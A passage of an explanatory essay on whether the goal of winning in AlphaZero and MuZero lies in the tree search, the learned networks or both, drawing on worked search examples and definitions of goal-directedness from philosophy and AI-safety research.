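# Where goal-directedness resides in AlphaZero and MuZero: the tree search, the learned networks, or both

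## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with no human games and no knowledge beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it beat a champion program in each game and lost none of its hundred chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. MuZero followed in 2019. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games without receiving their rules, and also learned 57 Atari video games.

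Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's published method but spreads the training over many computers (Chessprogramming wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*). Anyone can download its networks, and most of the recent experiments on how such networks work internally use them.

AlphaZero and MuZero play as if they wanted to win. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 paper on AlphaZero, describes games in which the program gave up pieces for an advantage that came much later. The programs combine a search procedure, which people wrote and training doesn't change, with neural networks that take in a position and output numbers. The search procedure relies on those numbers to tell a promising middlegame from a hopeless one, and the networks don't make moves themselves. It is therefore not obvious which part, if any, has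 the goal of winning, so this section starts with what each part does when the program picks a move.

### One network with two outputs

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns a pair, (p, v) = f(s). p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. v is a prediction of the game's result for the player to move, given as a number between −1 and +1, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The part of the network that produces p is called the policy network, and the part that produces v is called the value network.

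The terms "policy network" and "value network" suggest two separate networks, and the earliest AlphaGo programs did have two. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, merged them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a smaller version with 39 shared layers, followed by two layers for the policy alone and three for the value alone. Merging made the move predictions slightly less accurate, but it reduced the error in the values and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.) The paper attributes part of the gain to saved computation and more of it to the two tasks pushing the network towards a common representation. Locating the goal in the value network but not the policy network therefore means dividing what is a single network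 for most of its depth.

Both outputs come from one forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output. The input holds the last eight positions, plus details such as castling rights and repetitions. The hand-written program plays out moves in the tree search, not during that pass.

### What happens in a simulation

The procedure is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a legal move, with the current position at the root. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero replaced those games with the network's estimate of the position's value.

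The tree grows through simulations, each with four steps. The program first selects a path by starting at the root and taking the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. It then expands the tree by adding that position. Next, it evaluates the position with one forward pass, which yields a value v and a prior (the policy network's probability) for each available move. Finally, it backs the value up the path, adding one visit to each move and including v in that move's running average. The sign of v flips at each ply (one move by one player) because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

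Everything turns on the score in the selection step. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, give the rule in a plain form:

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position in the tree and a is a legal move from it. Q(s,a) is the average of the values that simulations have backed up through that move, and P(s,a) is the move's prior. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, including the one that first evaluated it, and N(s,a) is the number of simulations that continued through move a. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. For a move that no simulation has tried, AlphaZero sets Q(s,a) to zero, the value of a draw, as Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains. Lc0 instead uses the parent position's value minus a penalty, on the reasoning that moves with low priors are probably worse than the ones already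 tried.

The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits that move and rises slightly each time the search visits a different move, because N(s) grows. The search therefore eventually tries moves with low priors, but it may take a long time to do so. As visits accumulate, the average value Q comes to determine which move the search selects.

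The search applies the same rule at the opponent's positions, with values counted from the opponent's side. It has no separate model of an opponent such as Stockfish or a human grandmaster. It uses its own networks and rule to choose the opponent's replies, which is why Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, describe the search as a form of self-play.

After a set number of simulations, the engine plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average evaluation, since an average over two or three visits can easily be a fluke. Errors in an average tend to cancel, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this lets AlphaZero work with a neural network's imperfect estimates. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero faced used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the single decisive evaluation up to the root, so one misjudgement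 deep in the tree can affect the final choice. In that match, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish.

The 2018 paper shows a search from a real game against Stockfish at five stages, from a hundred simulations to a million. Silver and colleagues note that the search examined the pawn move 30.c6, but the engine eventually played another pawn move, 30.d5. A small invented example makes this kind of switch easier to follow.

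### A quiet move or a sacrifice

Suppose a position has two legal moves. One is a quiet move with a prior of 0.85, and every simulation through it returns a value of +0.1, a slight edge. The other is a sacrifice with a prior of 0.15. The value network rates the position after the sacrifice at −0.3 because the player is down a piece. But the opponent has only one reply, and the player then gives checkmate, two plies after the sacrifice. The constant c is 1.5.

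The first visit to the sacrifice ends in the position just after it, and the second ends after the opponent's reply. Suppose the value network still gives −0.3 there. The third visit reaches the checkmate. AlphaZero takes the value of a finished game from the rules, so this visit returns +1. Suppose every later visit finds the same win.

Since the root's own evaluation counts as a visit, N(s) is 1 at the start. The quiet move scores 1.28 and the sacrifice 0.23, so the quiet move gets the first simulation. It gets the next five as well. Before simulation 7, N(s) is 7, and the sums are:

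quiet move: 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.85 × √7 / 7 = 0.58

sacrifice: 0 + 1.5 × 0.15 × √7 / 1 = 0.60

The sacrifice gets its first try, returns −0.3, and its score drops to almost nothing. The turning points of the whole search look like this:

| Simulation | Visits before it (quiet, sacrifice) | Score of quiet move | Score of sacrifice | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1.28 | 0.23 | quiet |
| 7 | 6, 0 | 0.58 | 0.60 | sacrifice |
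| 8 | 6, 1 | 0.62 | 0.02 | quiet |
| 32 | 30, 1 | 0.333 | 0.336 | sacrifice |
| 59 | 56, 2 | 0.272 | 0.276 | sacrifice |
| 60 | 56, 3 | 0.27 | 0.57 | sacrifice |
| 113 | 56, 56 | 0.34 | 1.00 | sacrifice |
| 800 | 56, 743 | 0.73 | 1.01 | sacrifice |

The search tries the sacrifice a second time at simulation 32 and a third time at simulation 59, when it finds the mate. That raises the sacrifice's average value from −0.3 to +0.13, above the quiet move's +0.1, and every later simulation goes to the sacrifice. It takes the lead in visits at simulation 113. After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero ran per move in training, the sacrifice has 744 visits and the quiet move has 56, so the engine plays the sacrifice.

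The choice of move depends a good deal on the simulation budget. A search that stopped after 50 simulations would play the quiet move by 48 visits to 2. A player that used no tree search and just took the policy network's top move (the raw policy) would also play it.

The networks' outputs matter just as much. The prior determines how soon the search first tries the sacrifice, and the value determines how often the search returns to it. If the value network had returned +1 instead of −0.3 on the first visit, the sacrifice would have led from simulation 13. Both networks underrate the sacrifice in this example, but the search still finds this winning move because the selection rule keeps returning to neglected moves and the checkmate is close enough for the search to reach.

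### How the networks learn from the search

AlphaZero's training begins with random weights. The program plays against itself and runs a search of 800 simulations before every move. It then draws a move at random, in proportion to the visit counts, instead of always playing the most visited one, so that the games differ. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root (a quarter of the total, in AlphaGo Zero), so that even a move with a prior near zero may get a visit.

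When a game ends, the rules supply its result z: −1, 0 or +1. The program then has three things for each position along the way: the position itself, the search's visit counts as a set of proportions π, and the eventual result z from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the value network's prediction and the actual result. The second, a cross-entropy summed over the moves, is smallest when the policy network's probabilities equal the visit proportions. The third only discourages large weights. The updated network then guides the searches in the next games. For chess, Silver and colleagues repeated this cycle for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games, which took nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

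In the example, the search gives the policy network a training target of 0.93 for the sacrifice and 0.07 for the quiet move. The cross-entropy between this target and the old priors of 0.15 and 0.85 is 1.78; it would be 0.25 if the network matched the target exactly. One training step moves the priors only slightly toward the target. But if training moved them all the way and left the value estimates as wrong as before, the next search of the same position would try the sacrifice in its first three simulations and find the checkmate on the third instead of the 59th.

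The value network learns from the result of the same game. If the program plays the sacrifice and wins, the position after the sacrifice enters the training data with a result of +1 for the sacrificing side, where the network had predicted −0.3. The squared error is 1.69, and training pushes the prediction up. If the program samples the quiet move instead (a 7% chance), the position after the sacrifice never occurs in that game, and the value network learns nothing about it directly.

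The result of the game appears only in the value term of the training loss. The policy term rewards the policy network for matching the search, and would do so equally if the search favored losing moves. The result therefore affects the policy term only indirectly, through the values that guided the search's visits and any finished games the search reached. However, the policy and value networks share layers, so errors from the value term also change layers that the policy network uses.

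The AlphaGo Zero paper treats the loop as a case of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a way of playing and improving it. The search is the improvement step, because its visit counts usually select much stronger moves than the networks' raw probabilities do. Training then builds that improvement into the networks' weights, and the next search uses the updated networks.

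### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator, which is ordinary code that computes the exact position each move leads to. MuZero's search has no such code and uses a learned model instead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues build this model from three learned functions in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

The representation function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into an array of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted immediate reward and the next hidden state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), where k counts imagined steps from the present. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), which AlphaZero gets from its policy and value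 networks.

MuZero's tree search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. Each node holds a hidden state instead of a position, and each simulation calls g once to create the new node and f once to evaluate it. The constant c in the selection rule becomes a quantity that grows very slowly with the number of visits, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. In Atari, where scores have no fixed ceiling, MuZero also rescales the average values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. It uses 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari, which has far fewer actions to choose from.

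For training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first position with h, and then applies g five times, feeding in the moves that the players actually made. At every step it compares the predictions with the record:

loss = Σ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting position and the five steps after it. The reward error compares rᵏ with the actual reward, and the board games leave it out because they give no reward before the end. The policy error compares pᵏ with the search's visit proportions at that point in the game, as in AlphaZero. The value error compares vᵏ with the final result in the board games. In Atari, the target is the rewards of the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, so the value network also learns partly from the search there. The errors pass back through the whole chain, and all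 three functions learn together.

No term in this loss requires a hidden state to resemble a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that it need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct what the program observed. It only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies. If the location of a bishop makes no difference to any of these, the hidden state can omit it.

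MuZero's learned model works surprisingly well in searches that go deeper than the five-step chains it was trained on. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator, even when the search had about a hundred times as long per move as in training.

MuZero also separates the rules of the game from the goal of winning less cleanly than AlphaZero does. AlphaZero's simulator only applies the rules, so an engineer could reuse it unchanged in a program built to lose. In chess, MuZero's dynamics function learns how the game moves forward only insofar as this helps to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. In the sacrifice example, MuZero's third visit ends in an array of numbers, which the program can't recognise as checkmate. The search finds the win only if the value network returns a value close to +1 for that array.

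## What it means for a system or a part of it to be goal-directed

Which part of AlphaZero, if any, has the goal of winning depends on what it means to have a goal. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed quite different tests, which give conflicting results even for simple things such as a thermostat, or a lookup table that does nothing but list the perfect move for every position in a game.

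### Goals as a way to predict

The best-known behavioural view began with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance) or follow its program step by step (the design stance). An opponent who can do neither can take the intentional stance by assuming that the computer has certain goals and information, working out the most rational move for such a player, and expecting that move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the program.

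At that point Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer worked, not that it really had them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one. A thermostat barely qualifies, as it turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. The essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which summarises Dennett's argument, explains that the same device could regulate the water in a tank if it had a different sensor and output, so very little about the device ties its belief to temperature. Dennett sees no sharp line between the thermostat and a person, only increasingly rich connections to the world.

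In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett sets a stricter test than Dennett's. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and the goal of getting food unites behaviours that share no mechanism. A thermostat has one mechanism that covers every case, so describing it as having wishes doesn't unite different behaviours in this way. The perfect lookup table easily passes Dennett's test, since an opponent can predict its moves by working out which move wins.

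Dennett also gives an example of a goal that nobody wrote down. The designer of a chess program complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This description was useful to opponents, who could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though nothing in the program was equivalent to that sentence.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several programs that would fit the story of a chess program that brings its queen out early. One considers moves by the weakest pieces first and tries stronger pieces only if nothing scores well. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it gets to the queen too soon. Another has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, early queen play is really the opponent's goal.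 A third contains an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early, but Cummins denies that even this program believes it should. It executes the rule much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, but it does not represent the rule, as it does the pieces on the board, in a form it could reason from or check against evidence.

We can often predict a program's moves very well by attributing a goal to it, even if the goal has no location in the program, so AlphaZero's goal may not be in any one of its parts. Cummins's distinction between instructions and representations also applies within AlphaZero's tree search. The rule that picks the highest-scoring move is an instruction the program executes, while the values and visit counts are representations it uses and revises.

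### Putting a number on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. A player is goal-directed to the extent that "it is pursuing this goal" predicts its actions better than "it is acting at random". They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it comes to this:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ]

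π_β(a|s) = exp(β · U(s,a)) / Σ exp(β · U(s,b))

Here π is the player under study, and E averages over the situations s that it meets and the actions a that it takes. The number of available actions is n, U(s,a) is the average utility of taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The imaginary player π_β pursues the goal with competence β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. It is the most random of all players with the same average utility, so using it adds the fewest extra assumptions. Because β is chosen to fit the player under study as well as possible, a clumsy player can still count as goal-directed. In a whole game, the terms add up over the moves, and π_β also takes later moves into account.

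In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is then log 2, at which the imaginary mouse also gets the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the real mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip would give log 0.5 = −0.69, and the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

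The same calculation applies to chess positions with two legal moves, one winning and one losing. A program that finds the winning move in eight positions out of ten scores 0.19, and a lookup table that always gives the winning move scores 0.69. If each position has 30 legal moves and only one wins, the table scores log 30, or 3.40, because always picking the one winning move out of 30 is much stronger evidence of a goal than always picking the better of two.

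Doubling all the utilities doesn't change MEG, and MEG is zero for any goal that the player can't affect. A player that always chooses the worst action scores as high as one that always chooses the best, because knowing the goal is enough to predict either player's actions perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative for players who do worse than random would fix this, but they leave it out for simplicity.

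This matters for chess programs. In the earlier example, the raw policy always plays the quiet move, and the full system, given 800 simulations, always plays the winning sacrifice. On that position alone, both score 0.69 for the goal of winning. Telling them apart requires the minus sign or a larger set of positions.

### What happens when the payoffs change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. This excludes systems that do the best possible thing by accident, such as a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

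Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse that stands on ice between two squares and chooses which one to go to. It reaches the chosen square with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. These two probabilities swap if an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or if the ice starts sending the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent if it switches to the left in these cases, once it has had a chance to find out about the change. Their algorithm uses experiments of this kind to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

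A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, the kind of training by trial and reward that AlphaZero uses. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, since its weights no longer change.

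Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows the same for the lookup table by imagining two perfect players of noughts and crosses. One has a stored move for every position, and the other reads the rules and runs minimax, a search that assumes best play by both sides. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. One reader objected that some goal must have gone into making the table. That seems right, but the goal can belong to whoever made the table without being in the table itself.

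All such tests depend on information about the change reaching the system being tested. The minimax player adapts because it reads the rules, and the mouse on the ice also needs some way to detect the change. Before calling a part of AlphaZero unresponsive, one has to check whether that information could have reached it.

Psychologists had a similar test decades earlier, called outcome devaluation, which Anthony Dickinson and colleagues used on rats from the early 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat can't relearn what a press is worth. A rat that presses less than rats that still like the food was pressing to get the food, while one that presses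 just as much was pressing out of habit. Moderately trained rats tend to press less, and rats with very long training tend to keep pressing.

In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan modeled goal-directed choice as a tree search through the consequences of each action, and habit as a stored value for each action that only new experience can change.

Devaluation is stricter than the causal definition in one respect. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse discover the change over repeated trials, so an animal that acts only from habit could qualify as goal-directed if its habits eventually adjusted. Withholding the food during the final test prevents this relearning, and the equivalent for a neural network is to test it without retraining. The thermostat does better on this test because it responds at once when the dial is turned down, which shows that it adjusts to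 a new target, though it doesn't adjust to a heater that cools.

### Comparing options inside

A structural definition classifies a system by how it chooses its moves, rather than by the moves themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) counts a system as an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. Minimax meets this definition, but a lookup table doesn't, however good its moves are. A thermostat doesn't meet it either, because it compares a temperature with a set point but doesn't compare possible actions.

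Shah doubts that search is either necessary or sufficient for having a goal. Many people pursue goals without having a goal written into their brains that they use to pick actions. And a program could search its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A, which is hardly a goal in any interesting sense. A reader replied that this example depends on how the actions are named, and that a definition could rule out objectives that refer to names, which seems like a fair fix.

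Researchers also disagree about whether the definition should refer to a system's structure at all. In June 2020 the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. Shimi reasoned that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because they want to know whether it will be safe and competitive, which depends only on what it does. Two systems that act alike in every possible situation should therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one of them is a giant lookup table. Shimi accepted that source code may help people work out what a system would do, but argued that the definition should not refer to it.

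One critic answered with the example of AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible games and selects moves that do well in many of them. Its value network alone is still very good at Go, but it does not search through many games. The critic argued that an observer might struggle to tell the two apart from their play, but that knowing how they differ internally helps predict what each will do in positions where nobody has observed it. The two differ a little less than the example suggests, because a value network only outputs a number. To play at all, it needs code that tries every legal move and picks the one with the best number, which is a one-ply search.

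Another critic pointed out that goals cause behaviour, so it is strange to define a goal by the behaviour it causes. Yet another thought that behaviour can't reveal a system's goal without assumptions about how the system reasons, since an observer could otherwise attribute any goal to it. Shimi conceded that the original argument probably failed but kept the conclusion about systems with identical behaviour. The critic who had brought up AlphaGo considered such systems irrelevant, because no one could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically everywhere but work differently inside.

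About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called the earlier ideas confused. Shimi accepts there that checking whether a system has a goal probably requires knowing its internals, and rejects the behaviourist idea that mental states don't exist. Shimi still makes the modest claim that researchers need to understand more clearly the range of behaviour that goal-directed systems show, and that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that lead to such behaviour.

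Much of this dispute depends on the word "every". A lookup table that matched minimax in every situation would also have to match it under reversed rules, and under any other rules someone might devise. No collection of chess games covers all those cases. So whichever side is right about the definition, the internals of real programs provide information that the available games don't. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* keeps both the behavioural and mechanistic notions, and allows a system to have one without the other.

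### Weak skill and weak pursuit

A player may lose because it is bad at the game or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that most measures, MEG among them, run these together. Their own measure divides performance by what the system's capabilities allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average score, R₀ is the average score of random play, and R_c is the best average score possible with the system's capabilities. Suppose that against some chess opponent, random play scores 0 out of 100, a program scores 60, and the best score possible with its capabilities is 80. The program's GD is 0.75. A weaker program that scores 30, and could not have scored more with its capabilities, has a GD of 1.

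Finding R_c is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the separate skills a task requires. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model may measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% each time. The researchers first record the model's errors when it only has to estimate a block's height. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks it judges tallest.

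Most of the models the team tested in spring 2025 did worse on at least some tasks than their capabilities allowed. They often took too few measurements, though they took more when they only had to find a block's height. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

A chess program's goal-directedness score depends on what counts as a capability. If only what the network can do in one forward pass counts, a raw policy that plays as well as one pass allows scores 1, even if the full system beats it every time. The same policy scores much lower if the search that the network could have guided also counts.

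### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that several descriptions of the same system may work equally well.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples to MEG are weak. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, so every strategy is equally good and random wandering looks optimal. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whatever it does. But the formula gives zero in both cases, because if all actions have the same utility, the imaginary player acts at random for every β and predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly note that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, but a score of zero hardly overstates how goal-directed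 the mouse is.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win the match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time, and the same strokes can fit all three goals. They also object that the causal models behind MEG describe a single agent. If two mice must each guess what the other will do, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Chess also has two players, but it is an easier case because they take turns and see the whole board. A fixed opponent's replies can be treated as part of the environment, although a MEG score against one opponent may not hold against another.

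Rajcic and Søgaard also don't expect to learn much about a system's goals from examining its internals. Very different mechanisms can implement the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on facts outside the system. For example, an astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, whether or not she knows it. As evidence, they trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance.

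This counts against reading goals off raw weights, but raw weights are about the least promising place to look. Activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input, are a better one. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define a policy's goal-directedness as a ratio. They take the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for that function, and divide it by the probability of drawing the policy itself at random. A second version uses rare rewards, which should favour far-sighted policies. To apply this idea to language models, they trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of models trained on one word-piece per text from those of models trained on all of them. The classifier could still tell the two apart on a new set of texts, but it is unclear whether the difference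 has much to do with goals.

The best reply to the objection is that a goal is relative to a description but not arbitrary. Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that only someone using the right predictive strategy can see. Once a researcher has fixed a goal, a set of positions and a baseline, how well the goal predicts the moves is a matter of fact, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the measures as practical tools if people state their assumptions.

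Experiments can also separate descriptions that fit the same games. If someone changes what counts as a win, a program that aims to win should play differently from one that aims to repeat familiar moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one. AlphaZero is a fairly easy case because the result of the game is an obvious goal to test. The question is how its parts compare with respect to that goal.

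### Three questions for each part

Since the definitions give different verdicts on something as simple as a lookup table, no single one of them will settle where AlphaZero's goal is. It is more useful to put three questions to each candidate, whether that is the tree search, the policy network, the value network or the full system:

1. **Does a goal predict its behaviour?** The telling positions are those where the goal of winning and some duller explanation, such as copying moves that were common in training, lead to different moves. A part that doesn't choose moves, such as the value network, first needs a stated rule that turns its output into a choice.
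2. **Does it adjust when the payoffs change, without retraining?** An experimenter can change the payoffs in several places, for instance in the code that scores a finished game or in the numbers that the value network passes to the search. The answer may depend on which of these the part can register.
3. **Does it compare outcomes internally?** For the tree search, anyone can check this by reading the code. For the networks, researchers have to find future moves or results among the activations, and then interfere with them to see whether the chosen move changes.

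## The argument that the tree search is the agent

The tree search is the part of AlphaZero that looks most like an agent, because anyone who reads its code can see that it tries out moves and compares what follows. Some people go further and hold that it is the only part with a goal. The clearest version of this view came up in a dispute about AI risk. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, rejected the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise their reward. One commenter replied that AlphaZero does exactly that, its reward being the result of the game. The argument goes roughly like this:

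1. Only the tree search compares possible futures. The network just turns one position into numbers.
2. With enough simulations, the search would follow every line of play to its end, where the rules supply the true result. Any mistakes in the network's estimates would then wash out.
3. So the network makes the search faster but contributes no goal. In the commenter's words, it is "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm". (A cache is a store of earlier results that saves a program from computing them again.)

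So if anything in AlphaZero has the goal of winning, it is the search. Another commenter made the milder claim that such programs contain a part that maximises reward directly and learned heuristics that guide it. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network's estimates, so the program pursues those estimates rather than the reward itself.

### Giving up material to win

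As evidence, the commenter cited how programs of this type give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A program that had merely learned to favor captures wouldn't do this.

Suppose a Go program can choose between a move that wins 90% of the time, usually by 20 points, and a move that wins 95% of the time, usually by one point. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the moves have expected values of 0.80 and 0.90. The program picks the second, giving up 19 points of territory to raise its chance of winning by five percentage points.

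This is good evidence that the result matters and the margin doesn't, but not that the goal is in the search. The value network learned from the same results and doesn't account for the margin either. A player that chose the move with the best network value, without searching, would make the same choice.

### What the search can do without the network

In the hand-written code, only the search compares possible futures. But training could have produced a mechanism inside the network that represents later moves and weighs them, and reading the code can't rule that out. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in Leela's networks, and a later section describes their results.

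Without the network, the search also has little information for comparing moves. If the network returned a value of 0 for every position and the same prior for every move, all moves would have the same average until a simulation reached a finished game, so the search would spread its visits evenly. In a position with 30 legal moves and 30 replies to each, the first 30 of 800 simulations would try each move once, and the other 770 would not cover all 900 replies. This search would find a checkmate in one move but miss most things beyond that.

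So the comparing does happen in the search, but in most positions the search has nothing worth comparing until the network supplies it.

### How far 800 simulations are from the limit

Solid theory supports the claim about unlimited simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that in two-player games this kind of search converges on the result of perfect play by both sides. But getting close to that result would take a very large number of simulations.

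If a chess position has about 30 legal moves and a game lasts 80 plies, there are 30⁸⁰ possible games, or about 10¹¹⁸. A search of 800 simulations adds at most 800 positions to its tree. Against Stockfish, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million a minute. That would be enough to cover every line to a depth of four plies (about 840,000 positions) but not five (about 25 million).

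In practice AlphaZero searches much deeper than five plies along a few lines and barely searches the rest. The priors determine which lines it searches deeply. Suppose a winning move has a prior of 0.001, and the only alternative has the remaining probability and always returns +0.1. With the constant c at 1.5, as in the sacrifice example, the search first tries the winning move at about simulation 6,300. If the alternative returns +0.3, that happens at about simulation 42,000. The search eventually reaches the winning move, as the theory predicts, but an engine that stops at 800 simulations never tries it.

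There is a neat formula for how quickly the priors lose their grip. *Accelerating MCTS with Optimized Policies* (2026) explains an earlier result that the search's visit proportions approach the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(s,a) − (C / √N(s)) · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The first part is the average value of the moves chosen. In the second, π₀ is the prior, C is the exploration constant, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from π₀. The search therefore behaves as if it were maximizing value minus a penalty for departing from the policy network's suggestions. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so it has a tenth as much weight in a search of 80,000 simulations as in a search of 800.

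That fits the cache argument well for the policy network, but much less well for the value network. Q is an average of the value network's outputs, except on lines that reach the end of the game, and the formula doesn't make those outputs matter less as N grows. If a million simulations all stop in the middlegame, Q is an average of a million network estimates. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but if the network overrates a whole class of positions by 0.2, an average over such positions is also 0.2 too high.

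### Whether the network is really a cache

Deleting an ordinary cache makes a program slower but never changes its answers. The network is a cache in this sense only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, because at 800 simulations replacing the network often changes which move is chosen.

The network also differs from a cache, which returns a result that the program has already computed for the same input. The network returns numbers even for positions that no search has ever visited, which include most middlegame positions. In AlphaZero, its value output is learned from the results of finished games rather than from earlier searches.

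A defender of the argument can accept all this and say that a limit still shows what a system is doing. Someone who makes slips in long multiplication is still multiplying, because checking the work would bring the answer closer to the true product. The commenter argued in much the same way that the network's errors in evaluating positions don't change what AlphaZero optimises, because the system corrects them as it searches and trains more.

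I think this reply is partly right, but it treats two kinds of correction as one. More simulations correct errors within a single search, and this process has a proof of convergence. More training corrects the network itself, but nobody has a comparable proof for deep neural networks. The weights are fixed once training stops, so an engine with a wrong estimate in one match will have the same wrong estimate in the next. Correction through training is therefore better evidence that the training process aims at winning than that the finished program does.

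### Where the real result enters

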